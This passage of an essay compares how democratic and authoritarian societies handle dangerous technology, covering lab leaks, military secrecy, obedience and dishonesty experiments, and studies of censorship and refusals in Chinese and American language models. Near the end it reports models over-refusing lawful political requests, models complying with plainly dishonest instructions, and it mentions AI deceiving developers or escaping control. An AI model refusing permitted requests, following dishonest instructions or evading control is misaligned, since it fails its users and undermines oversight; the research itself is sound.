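In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran from a military laboratory to the city's southern edge, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, so the paper concludes that the laboratory had released spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it, though he had heard this second-hand.

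Local doctors had to identify the disease themselves, and officials confiscated records, though pathologists hid some. American intelligence analysts blamed the laboratory in 1980, but some allies and independent American experts found their evidence weak. Matthew Meselson, who led the later study, had leaned towards the Soviet explanation. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Party's chief in the region in 1979, acknowledged the military's responsibility 13 years after the outbreak. According to Alibek, the programme moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan and expanded it after the accident. The Moscow Times reported in 1994 that American scientists suspected the Sverdlovsk laboratory was still operating.

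Britain dealt with a leak much faster in 2007. On 3 August officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and other livestock, on a farm in Surrey. Four days later the safety regulator reported a "strong probability" that the virus had come from the nearby Pirbright site, shared by a government institute and the vaccine company Merial, according to CIDRAP News' *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007). The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* describes poorly sealed manholes and drains pierced by tree roots. Investigators thought that contaminated water had leaked into the soil and that builders' lorries had then carried the soil away.

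Here too, the openness came after the failure. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, relays a Channel 4 News report that Merial had described the faulty drains to the government in July 2004. It also says that the company and the institute then disputed who should pay for repairs. The government changed how it inspected such laboratories, but in November a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the drains again, though this time the drains contained it.

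The comparison favours Britain, because Soviet leaders had much more to hide. Pirbright made a legal vaccine against an animal disease, whereas Sverdlovsk worked on an illegal weapon for use against people. The escape of smallpox from a Birmingham laboratory in 1978, mentioned in the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*, is closer to Sverdlovsk in its danger to people. It killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked upstairs. The authorities identified the laboratory as the source almost immediately and traced her contacts. But that laboratory was also civilian, so a better test is how democracies behave when their armed forces have something to hide.

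### Military secrets in a democracy

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the record of American nuclear forces to test normal accident theory against a more hopeful rival. The rival theory holds that an organisation can run a hazardous technology almost without accidents if it trains people hard, duplicates vital parts and learns from its mistakes. Sagan found a long series of near-accidents by searching declassified files and interviewing former officers, although the forces had looked like a good example of the rival theory because they had never set off a nuclear explosion by accident.

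On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases in the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighter planes to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because somebody had loaded a test tape just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

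Sagan found that American units often did not report near-accidents fully, because a report could damage careers and the unit's reputation. The same motives led Soviet officials to hide bad news, but these units served an elected government in a country with a free press. Secrecy also stopped one command from learning what had gone wrong in another. Sagan's research depended on American law, which let him request secret files. No foreign scholar could have written such a book about Soviet forces at the time, so the number of known American near-accidents partly reflects American openness.

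American forces have also hidden accidents that did harm. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway, an Army test site in Utah, after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent there. The Army paid the farmers but denied responsibility. In 1998 a newspaper revealed that a 1970 Army report had called the evidence of nerve agent "incontrovertible".

The delays before the public learned the main facts look like this:

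| | Civilian site | Military site |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Three Mile Island: hours; Pirbright: 4 days; Fukushima meltdowns: 2 months | Duluth alarm: about 30 years; Dugway, the Army's own findings: 30 years |
| Authoritarian state | Chernobyl accident: 2 days; flaw in its control rods: more than a year | Sverdlovsk: 13 years |

In this small set, whether a site was military matters more than who governed the country. But the military cases differ in seriousness. The Duluth alarm hurt nobody, and the press suspected nerve agent in Utah within weeks. An American laboratory would probably have struggled to hide 66 dead civilians for 13 years, and the Soviet secret came out after that time only because the Soviet Union collapsed. The table still suggests that a democracy could lose much of its advantage in openness if it treated advanced AI as a military secret.

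### Germ weapons and private attackers

Governments have also made deliberate choices about dangerous biology. The United States developed germ weapons from 1943 until November 1969, when President Nixon renounced them. The Dugway incident had turned public opinion against such tests, and scientists, including Meselson, had argued to the White House that germ weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal and might give poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning germ weapons, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. It had tens of thousands of staff and developed weapons based on plague and smallpox.

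The rivalry view does not easily explain this contrast. Both countries had nuclear weapons, feared each other and faced the same temptation to cheat, yet they made opposite choices. Its defenders can answer that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, and no inspector could show them otherwise. The institutions view explains more of the difference, since an American program on the Soviet scale would have had to stay secret through two decades of elections, news reporting and scrutiny by congressional committees.

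However, American institutions were slow to control the earlier programme. In 1950 the Navy sprayed bacteria it thought harmless over San Francisco to study how a germ attack would spread, and residents learned of it only in 1976. The Central Intelligence Agency kept a small stock of shellfish toxin against Nixon's order until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. Congress found that violation in about five years, whereas the Soviet programme became known through defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

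The best-known attacks with such weapons in recent decades came from inside democracies. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult whose members included trained chemists, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The year before, it had killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto, where the police suspected an innocent man whose wife was among the victims. The police had been reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, and the law gave such groups strong protection. This supports the argument that authoritarian control can lower some risks, since a government that bans religious movements on suspicion might have broken up the cult before it made any sarin. But such bans also harm believers who have attacked nobody, as China's ban on Falun Gong shows.

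The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory that worked on defences against germ weapons. He killed himself before he could stand trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the danger came from someone the government had trained and trusted. The government responded by funding much more research on such germs, which gave more people access to them.

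Deaths are a poor measure of these dangers. The Soviet biological weapons programme killed at least 66 people by accident and, as far as anyone knows, nobody in an attack. Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters together killed 26. The Soviet stockpile could have killed millions, and Aum would have needed far better scientists to kill nearly as many. A state that hides a large programme can be the greater danger for decades without causing any recorded harm.

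### Deaths from natural disasters

Famous accidents are a biased sample, but economists can study every recorded earthquake, flood and storm, and governments don't control where earthquakes strike. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) compares annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002, allowing for differences in income, geography and institutions.

Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths from them. Kahn estimated that raising income per person from $2,000 to $14,000 in a country of 100 million people would prevent 764 disaster deaths a year. Money pays for warning systems, hospitals and stronger buildings. Countries that were more democratic and had better institutions also had fewer deaths. Countries with good institutions tend to be rich, so the effects of institutions and income are hard to separate. Good government may save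 lives partly by making a country richer.

Later research mostly agrees that institutions matter but disagrees about which ones. Costa (2012), in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, reports that earlier studies found fewer casualties where income was higher, inequality and corruption were lower, and governments were more democratic. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) found that earthquakes killed fewer people in democracies with a longer record of competitive elections, whose politicians could make more credible promises to enforce building codes. Persson and Povitkina (2017) found that democracies protected people better than autocracies did only where officials were competent and honest enough to carry out policy.

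Cuba shows that a poor authoritarian state with capable officials can keep disaster deaths low. Oxfam America counted only 16 deaths there from six major hurricanes between 1996 and 2002, thanks largely to compulsory drills and mass evacuations. Some authoritarian governments hide deaths, which would make democracy's true advantage larger than the statistics show, though nobody knows by how much.

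These studies measure how well a society protects people from dangers it did not create, such as earthquakes, so they cannot show whether dictatorships commit more dangerous acts. They do support the claim that safeguards differ between countries.

### From reactors to AI

The accidents fit the human-nature view's prediction that people everywhere will make errors and ignore warnings, and the institutions view's prediction that open societies will investigate and repair more. But the ignored warnings are less informative than they seem, because people remember the accidents that warnings failed to prevent. Suppose two countries each receive 100 serious warnings, the first acts on 90 and the second on 60, and one in ten ignored warnings ends in disaster. The first country would have one disaster and the second four. A historian who studied only the disasters would find an ignored warning behind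 all five and might conclude that the countries were equally careless, although the second ignored four times as many. That historian would also miss successes such as Onagawa.

A fair comparison would need a list of all the warnings each country received, including those that led to repairs made without publicity. Nobody has such a list for reactors. A list for AI would have to cover companies' private tests, which commercial secrecy can hide from voters and ministers.

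Physical evidence also played a large part in exposing these accidents. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl, and a map of where the victims had lived and worked and where livestock had died revealed the source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Foreign instruments could not detect a face recognition system wrongly flagging thousands of people, or a model deceiving its developers in a test. Insiders who can speak freely are therefore more important for AI than they were for reactors, and a government or company trying to hide a failure would be more likely to succeed.

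The largest difference from advanced AI is that these accidents had limits. Chernobyl spread radiation over much of Europe, but it destroyed one reactor, and engineers could then modify the others. Britain could repair its drains after Pirbright. Democracies' advantage in this record comes mostly from what they did after disasters. That advantage should carry over to AI failures of the same kind, such as an unreliable system in a hospital or a police force. If a system permanently escaped human control, only what people had done beforehand would matter, and nobody acted in time on the warnings that preceded the accidents in Pennsylvania, Bhopal, Fukushima and Pirbright.

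## Experiments and surveys on people in different societies

The managers who ignored warnings in Pennsylvania, Bhopal and Fukushima all worked in organisations with their own rules and pressures, so we cannot tell from the accidents how the same people would have behaved elsewhere. Experiments can partly separate people's own tendencies from the effects of their organisations. Researchers give people in several countries the same task, with the same rewards and no risk of punishment, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from the people, including what their society has taught them. The human-nature view implies that these differences are small. If they are large and match differences between political systems, institutions affect how many dangerous acts people attempt as well as how many the safeguards stop.

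### Obedience to authority

In 1961 and 1962 the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer played a teacher and had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but in most versions the volunteers could hear him protest. When they hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on. In one standard version 65% of the men continued to 450 volts, and Milgram found the same rate among 40 women.

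Milgram's own conclusion was close to the human-nature view. He said on American television in 1979 that if Nazi-style death camps were set up in the United States, any medium-sized town could supply enough staff to run them.

Researchers elsewhere repeated the experiment, and Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, gathered many of their results.

| Country and year | Participants | Obeyed to the end |
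|---|---|---|
| United States, 1962 | 40 women | 65% |
| South Africa, 1969 | 16 | 87.5% |
| United States, 1970 | 57 women | 91% |
| Australia, 1974 | 50 | 28% |
| United States, 1976 | 96 | 81% |
| Jordan, 1977 | 96 children aged 6 to 16 | 73% |
| Jordan, 1978 | 24 | 62.5% |
| Austria, 1985 | 56 | 80% |

These rates don't follow regime type. Jordan was a monarchy under martial law, yet participants there obeyed about as often as Americans did. The lowest rate came from democratic Australia, but there the orders came from someone the participants took for another volunteer. The American results differ by 26 percentage points, which suggests that details of the procedure matter a great deal. The samples are also small. A result of 62.5% from 24 participants is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%. In a later review (2012), Blass reported averages of about 61% for American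 studies and 66% for studies elsewhere.

These studies are good evidence that ordinary people in many countries will obey harmful orders. They are weaker evidence that political systems make no difference, because none of the countries in the table was a communist state and the studies were not designed to compare governments.

Milgram's other experiments support the institutions view more than his remark about death camps suggests. He ran about nineteen versions with roughly a thousand Americans, and by changing one feature at a time he moved obedience from almost zero to above 90%. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody went to the maximum. When two other "teachers" refused to continue, only 10% of participants went to the maximum. Obedience was highest when the participant only helped with the procedure and someone else pressed the switch. The participants came from the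 same population, so the arrangement of authority around them caused the differences. The versions that produced little obedience have something in common with a government whose officials regularly hear their superiors contradicted, but not with an American company whose employees never hear anyone contradict the chief executive.

Critics have questioned what Milgram measured. The psychologist Don Mixon argued that participants trusted the experimenter, who had assured them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. If so, they showed misplaced trust more than a readiness to harm. Gina Perry and colleagues later studied Milgram's archive and found that participants who fully believed the learner was in pain were less likely to obey. In a reply that Blass found persuasive, V. Lee Hamilton compared the participants to employees who cannot believe their company would endanger its customers,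 and so still make an unsafe product. An engineer who helps release a dangerous AI model because senior colleagues say it is safe would fit this comparison well.

Milgram's obedience experiment is less similar to the case of soldiers who fire on civilians. The philosopher Steven Patten distinguished authority based on expert knowledge, which the experimenter seemed to have, from authority based on office, which a dictator has. He argued that obedience to one is weak evidence of obedience to the other. When Blass showed students a film of the experiment and asked why the man in it obeyed, they ranked the experimenter's expertise and his right to give orders almost equally, but they were outsiders guessing at the man's reasons thirty years later.

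Knowing about the dangers of obedience does not seem to protect people much. In an unpublished experiment from 1982, Shelton gave participants a detailed account of Milgram's obedience experiments and then asked them to play the experimenter. The "teacher" was an actor who became angry, came close to tears and pleaded to stop. Of 24 participants, 22 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts. If people can fail to recognise the situation minutes after reading about it, ethics training alone is a poor safeguard for an army or an AI company under any government.

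### Cheating when nobody can check

Most misuse of power involves private gain as well as orders from above. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz gave 2,568 students in 23 countries a chance to cheat for money. Each student rolled a die twice where nobody else could see it and reported the first roll. Reporting a number from one to five earned that many units of money, and reporting a six earned nothing. An honest group would claim 2.5 units on average, while a group in which everyone lied as much as possible would claim 5.

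The economists compared these claims with an index of how common rule-breaking was in each country. The index combined corruption, the size of the untaxed economy and Freedom House's score for political rights, all measured in 2003, when the students were too young to have had much influence on them. Students from countries with less rule-breaking than the world average claimed 3.17 units on average, and those from the other countries claimed 3.53. The first group took about 27% of the extra money they could have gained by lying, and the second took about 41%.

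No one can tell whether an individual lied, but the totals for a group show roughly how common lying was. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a six, and honest people report one a sixth of the time, so the share of honest people is about six times the share who report a six. If 8% of a group report a six, about 48% are honest. The estimated share of honest people averaged 49% across countries and ranged from 4% to 87%. A similar calculation, starting from the number of fives, puts the share who lied as much as they could at 16% on average.

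Honest people were scarcer where rule-breaking was common, but the share of maximal liars had no relation to the index, which surprised Gächter and Schulz. This result partly supports each of the first two views of AI risk. Bostrom's argument about a destructive few requires only that every society has some ruthless people, and there seem to be about as many of them, on average, in well-governed countries as in badly governed ones. The behaviour of everyone else varied with the social environment. Many people seem to have reported the better of their two rolls, which bends the rule without inventing a number. If everyone did this, the average claim would be 3.47, very close to the figure for the countries with more rule-breaking.

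The index does not measure regime type. China and Vietnam had almost no political rights in the Freedom House data, yet both scored better on the combined index than Georgia, Guatemala and Tanzania, mainly because their untaxed economies were much smaller. Gächter and Schulz also found less cheating in countries with stronger limits on the executive, which is a more direct measure of political systems. But those countries also tended to be richer and more individualist, and 23 countries are too few to separate these influences with confidence. Gächter and Schulz think that institutions and values shape each other over generations.

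Another dice experiment, reported by Heather Mann and colleagues in 2016, found less difference between countries. A country's level of corruption predicted how dishonest people expected others to be, but not how dishonestly they behaved. If this result is more typical, people in corrupt countries may be too pessimistic about their neighbours. Their pessimism could still do damage, since an official who assumes everyone else takes bribes has less reason to refuse one.

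For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks, police stations and other public places in 40 countries, to see whether employees would email the owners. Employees contacted the owner of an empty wallet about 40% of the time, and the owner of one with about $13 in it about 51% of the time. The money raised the rate in nearly every country, although most people would expect it to tempt employees. Employees everywhere seem to have disliked the thought of being thieves, a shared feature of human nature that makes people safer.

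The share of employees who emailed the wallet's owner nevertheless ranged from above 70% in Switzerland to below 15% in China. Part of that gap came from how the test measured honesty. Chinese researchers who repeated it reported in 2023 that about three-quarters of employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner, although only about a quarter had sent an email. An employee who puts a wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner is honest, but Cohn's team would have counted that as a failure. This mistake is especially likely in comparisons between political systems, because countries with different governments usually also have different ideas of proper behavior.

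### One nation under two governments

East and West Germany had fewer such differences between them. Their people shared a language and a long history, but from 1949 to 1990 East Germany was a communist dictatorship with a planned economy and West Germany was a democracy with a market economy. At least at first, people did not end up on one side of the border because of how honest they were. After 1961 the Berlin Wall kept nearly everyone where they were.

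Ariely, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2014), in *The (True) Legacy of Two Really Existing Economic Systems*, approached 259 citizens who were waiting in Berlin offices for passports or identity cards. Every adult German needs one of the two, so the sample was closer to the general public than a class of students is. Each participant rolled a die 40 times. Before each roll they silently chose the top or the bottom of the die, and after it they wrote down the number on that side. They earned one euro for each dot they reported on one randomly drawn roll, and they could cheat by pretending to have chosen whichever side was higher.

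An honest person would report the higher side in about 20 of the 40 rolls. The 98 participants with a West German family background reported it in 22 on average, and the 90 with an East German background in 24. The East Germans therefore cheated twice as much, reporting about four extra high rolls instead of two, but the difference was worth only about 15 cents per person. The two groups gave almost the same share of their winnings to a hospital, 72% and 70%.

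The gap was larger among people who had reached adulthood before the Wall fell, which fits the idea that life in East Germany caused it, but that comparison rests on only 41 people. Ariely and colleagues suggest that shortages got East Germans used to breaking rules. A delivery driver might have had to steal building materials to trade for a television, and an honest remark to a stranger could reach the secret police.

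Other differences could also explain the gap. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before the Wall went up, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. East Germans were also poorer, and after 1990 many felt that the West had treated them unfairly, a feeling that can itself make people cheat. Participants' ratings of their own standard of living did not predict their cheating, which counts against present poverty as the explanation but does not rule out the effects of past shortages.

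*The impact of two different economic systems on dishonesty* (2019), a fuller version of the research by Ariely, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, adds support to the resentment explanation. It linked the East Germans' extra cheating to situations where "social interactions are possible", meaning where they had contact with the western system. If life under the dictatorship had simply made people less honest, the effect should have appeared whether or not they had met West Germans. In 2021, a journal retracted a different honesty paper by Dan Ariely and others because it contained fabricated data. Ariely denied fabricating the data, and the retraction did not concern the German experiments.

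Findings on other kinds of behaviour are mixed. Heineck and Süssmuth found that East Germans still trusted other people less than West Germans did and were less likely to see them as fair, but were no longer more willing to take risks. Auer, Berg and Hoffmann (2025), in *Inter- and intragenerational differences in corrupt behavior*, invited 168 Germans to play an online game in which they could offer bribes. The younger generation, which had little or no experience of the dictatorship, was more willing to bribe than the older one. This is the opposite of the age pattern in Berlin, so any effect of the old system probably depends on the kind of dishonesty and on what happened to people afterwards.

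Even a perfect comparison of East and West Germany could not separate the effects of dictatorship from those of a planned economy, because East Germany had both. People there learned to break rules because of shortages, which the planned economy caused. China today is a dictatorship without such shortages. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare people who grew up in a capitalist dictatorship, such as Spain under Franco, with similar people from a democracy.

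### When a machine does the cheating

None of these experiments involved AI. Nils Köbis and colleagues used a similar task to study it in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Their participants also earned more by reporting higher die rolls, but some could have a machine report for them. They could give it exact rules, train it on examples, or set a goal somewhere between accuracy and maximum profit.

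About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five stayed honest when they only had to set a goal for an AI that reported the rolls for them. Moving a control towards "profit" doesn't require telling a lie or asking for one, which probably makes the dishonesty easier to ignore. Milgram's participants likewise obeyed most when someone else pressed the switch.

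The researchers also asked people and language models to follow plainly dishonest instructions. Most human helpers refused, while the models usually complied. Forethought's argument about AI-enabled coups depends on this difference. Developers can train models to refuse more often, so the second finding may not last. The first finding is about human motives and could hold however much the models improve.

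Köbis and colleagues did not compare political systems, and they recruited mainly Americans online, so we can't assume that the effect is equally large everywhere. In Gächter and Schulz's experiment, people in countries with more rule-breaking were already more willing to bend rules in person, so a machine might change their behaviour less. But the change might be larger if they expected nobody to object. Running a version of Köbis and colleagues' experiment in a dozen countries would cost little and would directly test the view that the risks of AI come from human nature.

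### From dice to generals

The die-rolling experiments measured students' inclination to lie for a few coins when the lie hurt nobody in particular. The experimenters deliberately removed outside influences so that only private motives would remain. A general who orders drones to fire on a crowd faces far larger consequences and has lawyers, rivals and loyal subordinates around him. People's inclinations can matter very little where the chance of exposure is high.

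Behavior in small games predicts some conduct outside the laboratory. The economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang gave a dice task to nurses in Indian government clinics and found that those who appeared to cheat were more often absent from work without permission. Among university students in Bangalore who did the same task, the apparent cheats were more likely to want government jobs. When other researchers gave a similar task to students in Denmark, where corruption is rare, the honest students were more likely to prefer public service.

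India and Denmark are both democracies, so this contrast concerns corruption more than regime type. But it shows that two countries could have equally honest populations and very different officials, if each attracts a different part of its population into government. Gächter and Schulz's national averages, which come from students, would not capture that difference.

Armies probably select for obedience too. A man who took part in a 1967 experiment like Milgram's wrote to Milgram fifteen years later that it was easier to avoid organisations that depend on obedience than to defy authority inside them. If many people reason as he did, the least obedient stay out of the army, and those who join will obey more readily than Milgram's volunteers from the general public.

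There is no comparable evidence about the leaders of AI companies or the few officials who would control a national AI project. They are too few and too busy for experiments, and they did not reach their positions by chance. Their decisions also differ in kind from the choices in a dice game. An executive who releases a risky model may sincerely believe that it is safe, and dice games don't measure that kind of self-deception. The experiments are most informative about people who would use AI in ordinary jobs, such as police officers, clerks and salespeople, and least informative about the people who could cause a catastrophe.

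Differences between countries could still increase the harm from ordinary misuse. Suppose that dangerous acts with AI varied as cheating did in Gächter and Schulz's experiment, where students in the countries with more rule-breaking took about one and a half times as much undeserved money. If people in a society with less rule-breaking committed 10 such acts a year, people in one with more would commit about 15. If the first society prevented harm from eight in ten acts and the second from half, they would suffer 2 and about 7.5 harms. In the earlier example, with 10 acts in each society, the figures were 2 and 5. But the extra harm would depend on how common rule-breaking was, and China scored better on that than some countries with competitive elections.

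### Values and forecasts

What people would do with great power also depends on what they think is right. Althaus's work on malevolent leaders stresses rare and extreme personalities. Clare Harris, Althaus and colleagues surveyed people in several countries about a more common attitude, the belief that some people deserve to suffer forever. They asked whether participants agreed with statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". A future ruler who held such beliefs might be able to use advanced AI to act on them.

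Between 16% and 19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported eternal punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. To count as consistent, a person had to agree with a statement supporting it, choose "Forever" from eleven possible durations and say that at least 1% of people deserved it. The survey compared whole societies, so the difference does not show that China's system of government produces harsher values. The similarity is at least as striking, because 10% or more of respondents in both countries seemed willing to create endless suffering, although most people in China have no religion that teaches eternal punishment.

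These figures should be treated with caution because many participants did not pay attention. The researchers began with 2,980 people and kept only 1,084 after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or contradicted themselves about percentages. Before these exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to believe that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Among the Chinese respondents who remained, a quarter gave a figure of at least 10%. Because the exclusions changed the Chinese results so much, the remaining Chinese answers may also be less reliable than the American ones.

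Harris and her colleagues designed the three-part test to exclude random answers, and they say that the result hardly changes if no one is excluded. Someone who clicked at random, with an even chance of agreeing with the statement, would pass about 4% or 5% of the time, mainly because "Forever" was one of eleven options. Random clicking could therefore inflate the results but not explain all of them. People who always chose the last option are a greater problem, because "Forever" came last. Respondents who ticked a box about hell may also never have thought about what building one would mean.

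*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the largest recent survey of experts. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland instead asked 272 AI experts in 37 countries what they expect to happen. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. According to TechTarget, the experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if present trends continued.

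With better precautions, five categories stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Centralisation of power bears most directly on political systems. Experts who expect power to remain dangerously concentrated despite serious efforts to reduce the risk doubt, in effect, that present safeguards can be made strong enough in time. The category covers companies as well as governments, and the experts did not say that the danger was confined to authoritarian states.

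The percentages are less alarming and less precise than they seem. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died, and Hurricane Katrina cost the United States more than that in 2005. The 272 experts also saw one another's answers, so their judgements were not independent. Nobody can check their forecasts yet because the five years have only begun, whereas the dice and wallet experiments, despite their limits, recorded what people did.

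## Tests of AI models built in the United States and China

Researchers can run the same test on an AI model thousands of times, which they can't do with the heads of AI companies, and can change a single word in a request to see whether the answer changes. If a country's political system makes its AI more dangerous, part of the effect might be on the models themselves, and these tests could detect it. They easily show that Chinese models avoid subjects the Chinese government censors, but it is much less certain that these models are easier to misuse or harder to control.

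### Questions about Chinese politics

Chinese law requires this avoidance. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that undermines national unity or encourages people to overturn the socialist system. A company must register its service with the internet regulator before launch. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025.

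In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

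Weaker technology cannot fully explain the difference between the Chinese and American models, because the difference shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Language cannot fully explain it either. All the models refused more often when asked in Chinese than in English, but this effect was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models, 10%, came from a version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits with the rules having caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove a cause.

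Some censorship is harder to see than a refusal. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, to comment on 646 topics taken from articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. Twenty topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced neither result.

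Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model and had it write the answer. R1's own answers used words such as "oversight", "media" and "law" less often than the second model's did. Counting words is a crude method, because an answer can discuss an event without naming it, or name it and then repeat official slogans.

The 1.9% refusal rate is far below Pan and Xu's 36%, but Pan and Xu also counted replies in which the model politely said it could not answer. An auditor who looked only for error messages would have concluded that DeepSeek censored almost nothing.

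### The same petition in two countries

A high refusal rate could mean that a model is cautious about everything. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 216 requests from imaginary citizens who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the cities and the word for the government between versions of each request. They tested four models from each country, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

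| Requests in English | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign democracy, such as the United States | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| About a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Asking for help to organise other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi offered a practical plan to a user who wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and recommended official channels.

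The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Earlier research similarly found that censors on Chinese social media often leave criticism online but remove posts that could bring a crowd together, because the government worries more about people organising protests than about complaints.

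The models are less selective than those censors, since 42% is a high refusal rate for mere criticism. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as harmless in this sense, so they can recognise the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company may make its models refuse too much because the government would punish it if they refused too little. This could also hurt the government, which would hear fewer complaints about corruption and failed policies if citizens came to rely on AI that refused to help write them.

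The American models refused some requests about China but none about the United States. Caution about users' safety may explain these refusals, since organising a petition is riskier in China, and could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals. Testing requests about another dictatorship, such as Russia, would help to separate such caution from bias in favour of the Chinese government, but the experiment compared China only with democracies and fictional places.

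The language of the request also changed the form of the censorship. The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The rates of outright refusal for requests about China and requests about a democracy differed by about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. The gap in Chinese was wider when Liu and colleagues counted deflections as refusals.

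For political content, these experiments strongly support the institutions view. The same request gets a different answer depending on whose government it concerns, as we would expect from Chinese law and the habits of Chinese censors. The restrictions may also affect people outside China, because Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A company in Brazil that builds a product on such a model will import any restriction that training built into it, but not a filter that runs only on the Chinese company's website. Liu and colleagues could not fully separate trained restrictions from filters, though they found a smaller version of the gap in two open-weight models.

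### State media in American models

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, because developers train them on text from the web. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge their readers or block AI companies. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence from the training data to the models' answers.

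The researchers first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 1.6% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. American commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this material, so it was probably in their training data.

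To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

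American companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on their commercial models. Waight and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Raters who did not know which language each question was asked in judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that did not concern China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

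The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of one language, and questioned OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. Newer models showed the same pattern. This part of the study shows only a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may have other reasons to describe its government kindly. The Llama experiment makes influence through training data more plausible, though it used a small and fairly old model.

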